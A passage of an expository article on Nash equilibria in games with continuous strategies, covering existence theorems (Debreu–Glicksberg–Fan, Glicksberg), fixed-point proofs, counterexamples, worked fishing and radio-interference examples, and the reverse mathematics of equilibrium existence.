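# Nash equilibrium in games with continuous strategies: existence, uniqueness and the social optimum

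## Games with continuous strategies: definitions and two examples

In game theory, a game is a model of several decision-makers, called players, whose results depend on one another's choices. A game has continuous strategies when each player picks from a continuum, such as any number of hours between 0 and 12 or any division of a budget, rather than from a short list. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

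Economists use such games to model firms that choose how much to produce, and engineers use them to model radio transmitters that set their transmission power. In each application, the main questions are whether the game has an equilibrium, whether it has more than one, how to find one, and how far the players fall short of the best they could do together.

According to *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), the idea of a Nash equilibrium first appeared in 1838, in Antoine Augustin Cournot's study of two firms that produce the same good. A firm can produce any amount, so Cournot's equilibrium was already one in continuous strategies. John Nash gave the general definition in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

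### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The game has $n$ players, numbered from 1 to $n$. Player $i$ chooses a strategy from a strategy set $X_i$. A strategy can be a single number or a list of numbers, such as a transmitter's power on each of several frequency bands. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one strategy for each player, and $x_{-i}$ is the same list without player $i$'s entry. A payoff function $u_i$ assigns a number to every profile, and player $i$ wants that number to be as large as possible. If a player wants to minimize a cost, such as a delay, the payoff is minus the cost.

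A best response of player $i$ to $x_{-i}$ is a strategy in $X_i$ that maximises $u_i$ while the others' strategies stay put. There may be one, several or none. A Nash equilibrium is a profile $x^*$ in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others':

$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } x_i \in X_i.$$

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, put this geometrically. He treated a profile as one point in the product of the strategy sets, and he said that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the second. An equilibrium is then a profile that counters itself. This turns the search for an equilibrium into the search for a fixed point, a point that a mapping sends to itself, and mathematicians already had theorems about fixed points.

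The definition covers only moves by one player at a time, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two players could both gain by moving together. It also doesn't describe how the players reach an equilibrium or guarantee that all equilibria of a game are equally good. Nash noted that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any two equilibria give the players the same payoffs, but that this can fail in other games.

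A pure strategy involves no randomisation, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A player who uses a mixed strategy cares about the expected payoff. With $k$ moves to choose from, a mixed strategy is a list of $k$ non-negative numbers that add up to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a line segment for two moves and a triangle for three. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, treated mixed strategies as points of a simplex and extended each payoff to a function that is linear in each player's own mixed strategy. A finite game with mixed strategies is therefore itself a game with continuous strategies and unusually simple payoffs.

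In the budget games of *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025), each player's strategy set is also a simplex, but a point in it represents a division of a fixed budget rather than a lottery, and the payoffs do not have Nash's linear form.

### Conditions on strategy sets and payoffs

Most theorems about these games rest on five properties. Two of them describe the strategy sets and three describe the payoffs.

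| Property | Meaning | A case that has it | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex set | It contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points | The interval $[0,12]$ | The two settings of an on-off switch, $\{0,1\}$ |
| Compact set | It is bounded and closed, so it includes its own edge | $[0,12]$ | $[0,12)$, which omits 12, and $[0,\infty)$, which has no upper limit |
| Continuous payoff | Small changes in the profile make only small changes in the payoff | $x_1(12 - x_1 - x_2)$ | The profit of a shop that wins every customer if it is a penny cheaper than its rival and none if it is a penny dearer |
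| Concave payoff | Its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points | $8x - x^2$ | $x^2$ |
| Quasi-concave payoff | The own strategies that give at least any stated amount form a convex set | $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ | $(x - \tfrac12)^2$ on $[0,1]$ |

Concavity means non-increasing returns, so each further unit of effort adds no more than the last one did. Quasi-concavity is a weaker condition, which on an interval only rules out a payoff that falls and later rises again. The function $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ gets steeper as $x$ increases, so it is not concave, but it is quasi-concave because it never falls. For example, the points where it is at least $\tfrac14$ form the single interval $[\tfrac12, 1]$. The function $(x - \tfrac12)^2$ is not quasi-concave on $[0,1]$, because the points where it is at least $\tfrac1{16}$ form two separate intervals, $[0, \tfrac14]$ and $[\tfrac34, 1]$.

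If a player's strategy set is convex and the payoff is quasi-concave in that player's strategy, then the set of best responses is convex. If the payoff is strictly quasi-concave, the player has at most one best response. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) takes this result from Sundaram (1996) and presents it alongside the existence theorem that depends on it.

Both properties concern a player's own strategy, with everyone else's fixed, so they don't restrict the payoff's curvature when several players change strategies at once. A concave game is one with compact convex strategy sets and continuous payoffs, each concave in the player's own strategy. The term goes back to Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). Nash's finite games with mixed strategies are a special case, since each player's expected payoff is linear, and therefore concave,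 in their own mixed strategy.

A game with convex, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs can have no pure-strategy equilibrium if the payoffs are not all quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Suppose a hider picks a point $x$ in $[0,1]$ and a seeker picks a point $y$ in $[0,1]$. The hider earns $(x-y)^2$ and the seeker loses the same amount. The seeker does best by choosing the hider's point, but the hider then does best by moving to the farther end of the interval, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium if the hider can randomise, in which the hider picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the seeker picks $\tfrac12$. The expected squared distance is then $\tfrac14$, and neither player can improve on it alone.

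### The social optimum

A social optimum is a profile that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, $u_1(x) + \dots + u_n(x)$. A profile is Pareto efficient if no other profile makes some player better off and none worse off. Every social optimum is Pareto efficient, because making one player better off and none worse off would raise the sum. The converse is false. If two players can reach only the payoff pairs (5, 5) and (12, 0), both are Pareto efficient, but only the second maximises the sum.

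As that example suggests, the social optimum can be a harsh standard, since it ignores how payoffs are distributed among the players. It also requires payoffs that can sensibly be added. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, recommend the Pareto comparison when payoffs are abstract numbers that only express a player's preferences, and use sums when payoffs have a concrete meaning such as money or network delay. If the second player's payoff in the same two pairs is measured in units a tenth the size, the pairs become (5, 50) and (12, 0), and the optimum switches from one outcome to the other. Changing the units doesn't affect best responses, so the equilibria stay the same.

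The Prisoner's Dilemma meets neither standard. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, each player has a cost of 4 in the only equilibrium, but they could reduce this to 2 each by coordinating.

Compactness and continuity guarantee that a social optimum exists, because a continuous function on a non-empty compact set always reaches its maximum. The set of profiles is compact if every strategy set is, and a sum of continuous payoffs is continuous. Without compactness, an optimum may not exist. For example, if each player may name any number below 5 and earns the number named, a player can always increase the total by naming a higher number. The same theorem guarantees each player a best response to any choices by the others. It does not guarantee an equilibrium, and the game between the hider and the seeker has none. An equilibrium is harder to guarantee because a single profile must maximize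 each of the $n$ players' payoffs over that player's own strategy, while an optimum only has to maximize one function.

### Example A: a shared fishing ground

Suppose $n$ players fish the same lake. Each picks an effort $x_i$ in $[0,12]$, in hours, and the catch from an hour of fishing is worth 12 minus the total number of hours that everyone fishes. Player $i$ earns

$$u_i(x) = x_i\,(12 - x_1 - \dots - x_n).$$

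An hour of fishing therefore lowers the return on everybody's hours, and the player who adds it bears only part of that loss.

To find the best response, write $S$ for the other players' total effort. Player $i$ then earns $x_i(12 - S - x_i)$, a downward-opening parabola whose slope is $12 - S - 2x_i$. The slope is zero at $x_i = (12 - S)/2$. If $S$ is 12 or more, fishing cannot pay and the best effort is zero. So the best response is

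$$x_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{12 - S}{2}\right).$$

It never exceeds 6, which means that the upper limit of 12 hours plays no part.

Now let $X$ be the total effort of all the players in an equilibrium. For anyone who fishes, $2x_i = 12 - S$ rearranges to $x_i = 12 - X$. The right-hand side is the same for every player, so all who fish put in equal effort. Nobody stays ashore, either. An idle player would need the others' total to be at least 12, but then $12 - X$ would be zero or negative for the players who are supposed to be fishing. All $n$ efforts therefore equal some $x$ with $x = 12 - nx$, which gives

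$$x = \frac{12}{n+1}.$$

This is the only equilibrium. For $n = 2$, each player fishes 4 hours, each hour returns $12 - 8 = 4$, and each player earns 16. A player who alone switches to 3 or 5 hours earns 15. Each would earn 18 if both fished 3 hours, but that profile is not an equilibrium because the best response to a partner who fishes 3 hours is to fish 4.5 hours, which earns 20.25.

With more players, each fishes less but the lake is more crowded. Five players fish 2 hours each, 10 in all, and earn 4 each. Teachers run a larger version of this game in class. MobLab's *Tragedy of the Commons Guide* replaces 12 with 120 and uses groups of five, so the same formula gives 20 hours per student.

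### Example B: two transmitters that interfere

Two radio transmitters share a frequency. Each picks a power $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ and earns

$$u_i(x) = x_i(3 - 4x_j) - x_i^2,$$

where $j$ is the other transmitter. A unit of power is worth 3 when the other is silent, the other's signal drowns out that value at a rate of 4, and the squared term is the cost of power.

The slope of the payoff in $x_i$ is $3 - 4x_j - 2x_i$, which is zero at $x_i = \tfrac32 - 2x_j$. That value can fall outside the permitted range. When it does, the best response is the nearest end of the range, since the payoff is concave in $x_i$:

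$$x_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j \le \tfrac14,\\[2pt] \tfrac32 - 2x_j & \text{if } \tfrac14 \le x_j \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } x_j \ge \tfrac34. \end{cases}$$

This is a straight line clipped at 0 and 1. We can find the equilibria by taking the possible values of $x_1$ in turn. If $x_1 = 1$, the second transmitter's best response is 0, and the first transmitter's best response to 0 is 1, so (1, 0) is an equilibrium. By symmetry, (0, 1) is another. If $x_1$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, then $x_2$ must lie between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, so both best responses are on the sloping part of the line. Solving $x_1 = \tfrac32 - 2x_2$ and $x_2 = \tfrac32 - 2x_1$ gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the only other equilibrium.

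At the equilibrium (1, 0), the active transmitter has a payoff of 2 and the silent one has a payoff of 0. The silent one cannot gain by switching on, because each unit of its power would add $3 - 4 = -1$ to its payoff. The equilibrium (0, 1) is the same with the roles reversed. At the third equilibrium, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, each transmitter has a payoff of $\tfrac14$. This profile is the midpoint of the other two, but its total payoff is $\tfrac12$, while theirs is 2. The sum of the payoffs is therefore not concave in the two powers together, even though each payoff is concave in the player's own power.

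The example simplifies a real engineering problem. Rose, Perlaza and Debbah (2011) modelled two transmitters that each divide a fixed power between two frequency bands, in *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels*. A transmitter's strategy is the share of its power that it puts on the first band, and its payoff is a data rate, the sum of two logarithms. The best response is again a falling straight line clipped at 0 and 1. Its slope is minus the ratio of interfering to wanted signal strength, averaged over the two bands.

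Two such clipped lines can meet once, twice, three times or along a whole segment. They meet twice or along a segment only if the channel strengths happen to satisfy an exact relation. Rose and colleagues concluded that if those strengths are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the game has either one or three equilibria with probability one. It has three when the unclipped lines cross inside the square of feasible profiles and the product of their slopes exceeds one. Example B meets both conditions, since the lines cross at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and both slopes are $-2$, which gives a product of 4. If the wanted signal is always stronger than the interfering one, their model has a single equilibrium. Example B also has a single equilibrium if the 4 in its payoff is replaced by 1, with both transmitters at full power.

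### What proofs, hardness results and experiments can tell us

Examples A and B are both concave games, so the same existence proof guarantees at least one equilibrium in each, without locating it or counting the rest. Such proofs often assume that the game has no equilibrium and derive a contradiction, as Reny (2020) describes in a review of existence results. A uniqueness proof shows that there is at most one equilibrium, which requires a further hypothesis that Example B cannot satisfy. Uniqueness is usually proved separately and is harder to prove. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves existence from concavity and a fixed-point theorem, then adds a stronger condition on the payoff gradients to rule out a second equilibrium. Belmega, Djeumou and Lasaulce (2011), in *Power Allocation Games in Interference Relay Channels*, proved existence for three ways of relaying a signal but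 considered uniqueness only in a special case of one of them. A hardness result shows that no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game of a class, usually on the assumption that some other problem is hard. A particular game in the class may still be easy. An experiment cannot establish that an equilibrium exists or is unique, and it covers only the people, payoffs and instructions that the experimenters chose. But it can show which equilibrium those people play, if they play one at all, which the definition does not determine. Nash had already remarked, of a small game with three equilibria, that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them. In the laboratory game of *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, two workers choose how much effort to put into a system that runs as long as either one's unit works. The equilibria are (0, 6), (6, 0) and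 (3, 3), the same pattern as in Example B, and we can learn whether the workers share the effort or one leaves it all to the other only by observing them.

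## Existence proofs for continuous payoffs

The basic existence theorem for pure strategies is named after Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, who each published a version of it or of the mathematics behind it in 1952.

**Theorem (Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan).** A game with finitely many players has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if every strategy set $X_i$ is a non-empty, compact and convex set in a Euclidean space, and every payoff $u_i$ is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy $x_i$.

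The fishing game of Example A and the transmitter game of Example B meet these conditions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets the proof as an exercise for economics students, with the hint that it closely follows the proof of Nash's theorem. In both proofs, an equilibrium is a fixed point of the best-response mapping, so they rely on a theorem about when fixed points exist.

### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

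By Brouwer's theorem of 1912, every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. The one-dimensional case can be shown by drawing the graph of a continuous function $f$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ inside a square, along with the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. At the left edge the graph is on or above the diagonal, since $f$ cannot go below 0. At the right edge it is on or below the diagonal, since $f$ cannot exceed 1. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point $f(x) = x$. Gambarova and Glycopantis (2021), in *On the analytics of infinite game theory problems*, compare such a point to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

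Example B gives a graph of this kind. Suppose the first transmitter starts at power $x$, the second plays its best response, and the first then plays its best response to that. The first transmitter's new power is 0 if $x \le \tfrac38$, $4x - \tfrac32$ if $x$ is between $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac58$, and 1 if $x \ge \tfrac58$. The graph of this new power against $x$ meets the diagonal at $0$, $\tfrac12$ and $1$, which are the first transmitter's powers in the three equilibria.

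In more dimensions, the picture is no longer enough to prove the result. Narahari (2012), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*, proves the case of a triangle with Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling. Each point of the triangle has three non-negative coordinates that add up to one. If a continuous function $f$ from the triangle to itself has no fixed point, it lowers at least one coordinate of every point, because the coordinates of $f(x)$ also add up to one. Narahari then cuts the triangle into small triangles and labels each of their corners with the number of the first coordinate that $f$ lowers. The three corners of the large triangle get the labels 1, 2 and 3. A point on an edge of the large triangle can only get the label of one of that edge's two ends, because its remaining coordinate is zero and cannot fall.

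By Sperner's lemma, any labelling that follows these rules gives an odd number of small triangles with all three labels, so there is at least one. As the cuts get finer, some sequence of these fully labelled triangles closes in on a single point. By continuity, $f$ raises none of that point's coordinates. Their sum is constant, so $f$ cannot lower any of them either, and the point is a fixed point after all.

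Brouwer's theorem covers functions, but a player can have several best responses to the same profile. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers correspondences, which assign a set $F(x)$ to each point $x$ of a non-empty, compact, convex set. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to its own set, $x \in F(x)$. One exists if

- every $F(x)$ is a non-empty, convex subset of the original set, and
- the graph of $F$ is closed, so that if $x^k \to x$ and $y^k \to y$ with $y^k \in F(x^k)$ for every $k$, then $y \in F(x)$.

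In the one-dimensional picture, the graph may now contain vertical segments. For example, let $F(x)$ be $\{1\}$ for $x < \tfrac12$ and $\{0\}$ for $x > \tfrac12$, and let $F(\tfrac12)$ be the whole interval $[0,1]$. The graph runs at height 1, drops vertically at $x = \tfrac12$ and continues at height 0, crossing the diagonal at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The convexity condition excludes the case where $F(\tfrac12)$ is only the pair $\{0,1\}$. The graph is then still closed, but it never meets the diagonal, so there is no fixed point.

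### The proof

Let $B_i(x)$ be the set of player $i$'s best responses to the others' strategies in the profile $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the set of profiles that take one strategy from each $B_i(x)$. A fixed point of $B$ is a Nash equilibrium. The set of all profiles is non-empty, compact and convex because each strategy set is, so we only need to check Kakutani's conditions on $B$.

With the other players' strategies fixed, $u_i$ is continuous on the compact set $X_i$. By Weierstrass's theorem it reaches a maximum, so the best-response set $B_i(x)$ is not empty.

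If $m$ is that maximum, the best responses are exactly the strategies that give player $i$ at least $m$. These strategies form a convex set because the payoff is quasi-concave.

*The graph is closed.* Suppose that $x^k \to x$ and $y^k \to y$, and that $y_i^k$ is a best response to $x_{-i}^k$ for every $k$. Then for any other strategy $z$ in $X_i$,

$$u_i(y_i^k, x_{-i}^k) \ge u_i(z, x_{-i}^k).$$

Because the payoff is continuous, both sides converge as $k$ grows, and the inequality holds in the limit. So $y_i$ is at least as good as $z$ against $x_{-i}$. Since $z$ could be any strategy, $y_i$ is a best response. The theorem requires continuity in the whole profile, not just in each player's strategy separately, because player $i$'s strategy and the others' strategies change together on the left-hand side.

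Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile $x^*$ with $x^* \in B(x^*)$, which completes the proof. Because $B$ has a closed graph, the limit of any convergent sequence of equilibria is also an equilibrium. The version in *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu*, which comes from a 2019 textbook by Laraki and colleagues, therefore adds that the set of equilibria is compact. This set may contain one profile (as in Example A), three (as in Example B), or infinitely many.

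The conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium to exist but not necessary. If each of two players chooses $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ and earns $(x_i - \tfrac12)^2$ regardless of the other's choice, the payoffs are not quasi-concave, yet any profile in which both players choose an endpoint is an equilibrium.

### From Nash to Nikaido and Isoda

The fixed-point method came partly from economics. Debreu (1975) traced it to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Kakutani recast the lemma as his fixed-point theorem, and Nash was the first to use it to prove that a social equilibrium exists. An existence theorem for continuous strategies predates Nash's proof but covers only zero-sum games. According to *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026), Jean Ville showed in 1938 that a two-player zero-sum game with continuous payoffs on the unit interval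 has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Nash's 1950 proof covers finite games, including those that are not zero-sum, and takes up about half a page. It uses Kakutani's theorem, which Nash credited David Gale with suggesting. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so the best responses form a convex set, and because payoffs are continuous, the best-response correspondence has a closed graph.

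In 1951 Nash gave a second proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. It replaces best responses with a continuous adjustment. Each pure strategy is assigned a gain, which is how much more it would earn than the player's current mixture, or zero if it would earn less. The adjustment adds these gains to the current probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. At an equilibrium every gain is zero, so the probabilities stay the same. Conversely, every fixed point is an equilibrium. At least one pure strategy that a player uses earns no more than the mixture, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, rescaling would lower the probability of the zero-gain strategy, and the profile would not be a fixed point. Lecture slides from MIT illustrate the map with a penalty kick, where the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right and the only fixed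 point has both choosing each side half the time.

Debreu's 1952 paper replaced lotteries over finitely many moves with general convex strategy sets, and linear payoffs with quasi-concave ones. It also let each player's available strategies depend on the others' choices, a setup that HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* calls a "generalized game".

Fan and Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. This matters for mixed strategies because a probability distribution over $[0,1]$ cannot generally be described by a finite list of numbers. Their result holds in any locally convex space, which is roughly a space where every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. Game theorists still use it. For example, *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) derives its main existence result from the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem.

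Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda took a different route in 1955. They compared a profile $x$ with an alternative $y$ by adding up what each player would gain by switching alone:

$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_i \bigl[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr].$$

A profile $x$ is an equilibrium exactly when no profile $y$ makes the sum of the players' gains positive, where each player's gain is the change in payoff from switching alone from $x_i$ to $y_i$. If some player could gain alone, a $y$ that changes only that player's strategy would make the sum positive. This replaces $n$ separate maximisations with one, and existence then follows from Brouwer's theorem. Nikaido and Isoda could also weaken the continuity condition to require that the total payoff be continuous in the profile and each player's payoff be continuous in the others' strategies.

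In exchange, they assumed that payoffs are concave in the player's own strategy, since a sum of quasi-concave payoffs need not be quasi-concave. For example, $y_1^2$ and $y_2^2$ are both quasi-concave on $[0,1]$. Their sum is 1 at $(1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$ but only $\tfrac12$ at the midpoint, so the set where the sum is at least 1 is not convex.

### Games that break one assumption

If any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. This can happen even when every player always has a best response, as in the first two games below.

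A game with continuous payoffs may have no equilibrium if the strategy sets are unbounded. For example, two players each choose a number in $[0,\infty)$, and each wants to be exactly one unit above the other. Player $i$ earns $-(x_i - x_j - 1)^2$, which is continuous and strictly concave in $x_i$. The best response is $x_j + 1$, so there is no equilibrium, because two numbers cannot each be one more than the other. If the players may not go above 10, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 10.

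Randomising does not always produce an equilibrium when the strategy sets are unbounded. Khan and colleagues discuss a game of Abraham Wald's in which two players each name an integer and the larger one wins. Suppose the winner gets 1 from the loser. Against any lottery over the integers, a player can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as desired by naming a large enough number. Since the payoffs add up to zero, at least one player is always getting zero or less and can gain almost 1 by switching to such a number. The game therefore doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies.

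Khan and colleagues remove the difficulty by widening the definition of a lottery. They require only finite additivity, which means that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Ordinary probability theory also requires this for infinite sequences of events. Without that further requirement, a lottery over the integers can give every integer a probability of zero, so that its outcome exceeds any number the opponent names. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, in the sense that no player gains by switching to a pure strategy. However, no ordinary random device can carry out such a lottery. The expected payoff can also depend on whose lottery one averages over first, so they single out equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game.

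A game can lack an equilibrium when its strategy sets are not closed. Suppose two players each choose a number in $[0,1)$, and player $i$ earns $-\bigl(x_i - \tfrac{1 + x_j}{2}\bigr)^2$, so each wants to be halfway between the other's number and 1. The best response, $(1 + x_j)/2$, is always available because it is less than 1. But the only solution of the two best-response equations is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which is outside the strategy sets, so the game has no equilibrium.

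An equilibrium may not exist when the strategy sets are not convex. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and the first earns $(2x_1 - 1)(2x_2 - 1)$ while the second loses the same amount. The first wants the choices to match and the second wants them to differ, so one of them always gains by switching. If each player may choose any number in $[0,1]$, the payoffs are still continuous and are linear in the player's own strategy, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium. Narahari gives a similar game on a circle, in which one player wants the two to be close and the other wants them to be far apart. He uses it to show that the theorem needs quasi-concavity, but the example also violates convexity because a circle is not a convex set.

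**A payoff that is not quasi-concave.** A hider chooses $x$ and a seeker chooses $y$, both from $[0,1]$, and the hider receives $(x-y)^2$ from the seeker. This payoff is not quasi-concave in $x$, so the proof above fails at the convexity step. The hider's best responses to $y = \tfrac12$, for example, are only the endpoints 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set. With a pure strategy, the hider cannot guarantee more than 0, since the seeker may pick the same point, and the seeker can at best limit the loss to $\tfrac14$, by choosing $\tfrac12$. Because these two amounts differ, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

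To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose the hider uses a lottery with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The seeker's expected loss at $y$ is

$$v + (m - y)^2,$$

which is smallest at $y = m$ and nowhere else. In any equilibrium, therefore, the seeker does not randomise and chooses the hider's mean. Against a known $y$, the hider's payoff is largest at the endpoint farther from $y$. If $y$ is less than $\tfrac12$, the hider chooses 1 for certain and the mean is 1, which contradicts $y = m$. A $y$ above $\tfrac12$ leads to the same contradiction at 0. So $y = \tfrac12$, and the hider uses only the two endpoints. The mean is $\tfrac12$ only if each has probability $\tfrac12$, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

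Its value, the expected payoff that the hider can guarantee and the seeker can hold the hider to, is $\tfrac14$. With these probabilities, the hider's expected payoff when the seeker chooses $y$ is

$$\tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 (1-y)^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(y - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is never less than $\tfrac14$. At $y = \tfrac12$, the seeker never loses more than $\tfrac14$.

In *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off*, Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949) solved a family of zero-sum games that includes this one. In these games, the minimiser chooses from a compact convex set of dimension $d$, and the payoff is convex in that choice. The minimiser then has an optimal pure strategy. If the maximiser's set is also compact and the payoff is continuous, the maximiser never needs to randomise over more than $d + 1$ points. Here the seeker is the minimiser and has a set of dimension one, so the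 hider needs at most two points.

### Glicksberg's theorem on mixed strategies

If the players can randomise, the game between the hider and the seeker has an equilibrium, and so does every game with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets.

**Theorem (Glicksberg).** If a game has finitely many players, non-empty compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, it has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

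The theorem requires neither convex strategy sets nor quasi-concave payoffs. The set of mixed strategies is convex even if the set of pure strategies is not, because a mixture of two lotteries is a lottery. Expected payoffs are also linear in a player's own lottery. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg applied his infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem directly to these lotteries. A second proof uses only Nash's theorem for finite games and a limit. For strategy sets in Euclidean space, this proof has four steps.

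1. For each $k$, choose a finite grid in every strategy set such that each strategy is within a distance $1/k$ of a grid point. Compactness makes this possible. By Nash's theorem, the game on these grids has a mixed equilibrium $\sigma^k$.
2. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. So if a player moves from any strategy to the nearest grid point, the payoff changes by at most some $\varepsilon_k$, whatever the others do, and $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks to zero as the grids become finer. No player gains by moving to another grid point, so in the full game no player can gain more than $\varepsilon_k$.
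3. The lotteries on a compact set are themselves compact if convergence means that the expected value of every continuous function converges. Some subsequence of the $\sigma^k$ therefore converges to a mixed profile $\sigma$.
4. For every player $i$ and pure strategy $a$, step 2 gives $u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}^k) \le u_i(\sigma^k) + \varepsilon_k$. Because the payoffs are continuous, both sides converge along the subsequence, and in the limit $u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma)$. So $\sigma$ is an equilibrium.

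The last step can fail if payoffs jump, which is why discontinuous games need other methods.

The game between the hider and the seeker illustrates the limit. Let both choose from the grid $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$, with $k$ odd so that $\tfrac12$ is not on it. In equilibrium the hider still picks each endpoint half the time, while the seeker picks each of the two grid points nearest to $\tfrac12$ half the time. The value is $\tfrac14 + 1/(4k^2)$, which is $\tfrac12$ for $k = 1$, $\tfrac{5}{18}$ for $k = 3$ and about $0.253$ for $k = 9$. In the full game the seeker could gain $1/(4k^2)$ by moving to $\tfrac12$, but the hider could not gain by deviating. As $k$ grows, the seeker's two points approach $\tfrac12$, so the lottery between them converges to choosing $\tfrac12$ with certainty.

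Games covered by Glicksberg's theorem can have several equilibria, and these need not be simple. Gambarova and Glycopantis study a game on $[0,1]$ in which the first player earns $(y - \tfrac12)x$ and the second earns $(x-y)^2$. The game has no pure equilibrium. In one mixed equilibrium, both players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second player's expected payoff is $\tfrac12$. In another, the first player chooses $\tfrac12$ for certain, and the second player's expected payoff is $\tfrac14$.

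An equilibrium lottery can also involve far more than two points. Bohnenblust and colleagues mention a continuous zero-sum game on the unit square, found by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, in which each player's only optimal strategy uses every point of the interval. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Game on the unit square*, no general method solves such games, though some classes, including convex games, reduce to finite matrix games.

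### Why the proofs are non-constructive

An existence proof is constructive if it contains a procedure that finds the object, and the proofs in this section do not. The grid proof stops being constructive at step 3. We can find an approximate equilibrium of a grid game by listing the mixed profiles with rational probabilities and testing them one after another until one is good enough. But the exact equilibrium is the limit of a subsequence, and the proof does not specify which one. In Example B, the grid equilibria might switch back and forth between profiles near $(1,0)$ and profiles near $(0,1)$. At least one of these neighbourhoods must come up infinitely often, but we cannot determine which from any finite number of grids. A constructive procedure can still take far too long to run.

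Logicians use reverse mathematics to measure how non-constructive a theorem is. They start from a weak set of axioms, $\mathsf{RCA}_0$, which roughly covers what computer programs can construct, and ask which further axiom is just strong enough to prove the theorem. One such axiom, weak König's lemma, says that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each point contains an infinite path. At each fork along such a path, at least one side continues forever, but a finite search may not reveal which. For some of these trees, a program can describe the whole tree, but no program can follow an infinite path through it.

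Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that Glicksberg's theorem for compact metric strategy sets is equivalent to weak König's lemma over $\mathsf{RCA}_0$. In 2023, they and Takeshi Yamazaki had proved existence by finite approximation using a stronger axiom, $\mathsf{ACA}_0$, which is enough to decide whether any given program ever stops. They needed it to obtain the convergent subsequence in step 3, and they asked whether the theorem itself requires an axiom that strong.

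The new proof, by Peng and Peng, does not use a subsequence. They describe a mixed profile by an infinite list of numbers, the expected values of a countable family of test functions. They write the equilibrium conditions as an infinite list of constraints, each of which involves only finitely many of those numbers. Nash's theorem for finite games provides a solution to any finite set of these constraints, and weak König's lemma then gives a single solution to all of them.

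The other direction needs only one player. Given an infinite tree, let the player choose an endless sequence of left and right turns and lose $2^{-m}$ for every $m at which the first $m$ turns have left the tree. The best payoff is zero, which the player gets only if the sequence stays in the tree forever. If the player randomises in equilibrium, repeatedly choosing a turn that has positive probability still gives an endless path. A method that found an equilibrium of every such game would therefore find an endless path through every such tree. So some games have payoffs that a program can calculate to any accuracy, but no equilibrium that a program can calculate to every accuracy.

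Peng and Peng obtained the same equivalence for two-player zero-sum games on the unit interval whose payoffs are power series that converge everywhere and have rational coefficients, so smoother payoffs do not make existence easier to prove. The weaker system $\mathsf{RCA}_0$ is enough to prove that a game with finitely many players has an approximate equilibrium for any margin of error. Peng and Yamazaki showed in 2017 that Brouwer's theorem is also equivalent to weak König's lemma, so by this measure Glicksberg's theorem is no less constructive than Brouwer's, which Nash used in his second proof.

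## Existence proofs when payoffs jump or are not quasi-concave

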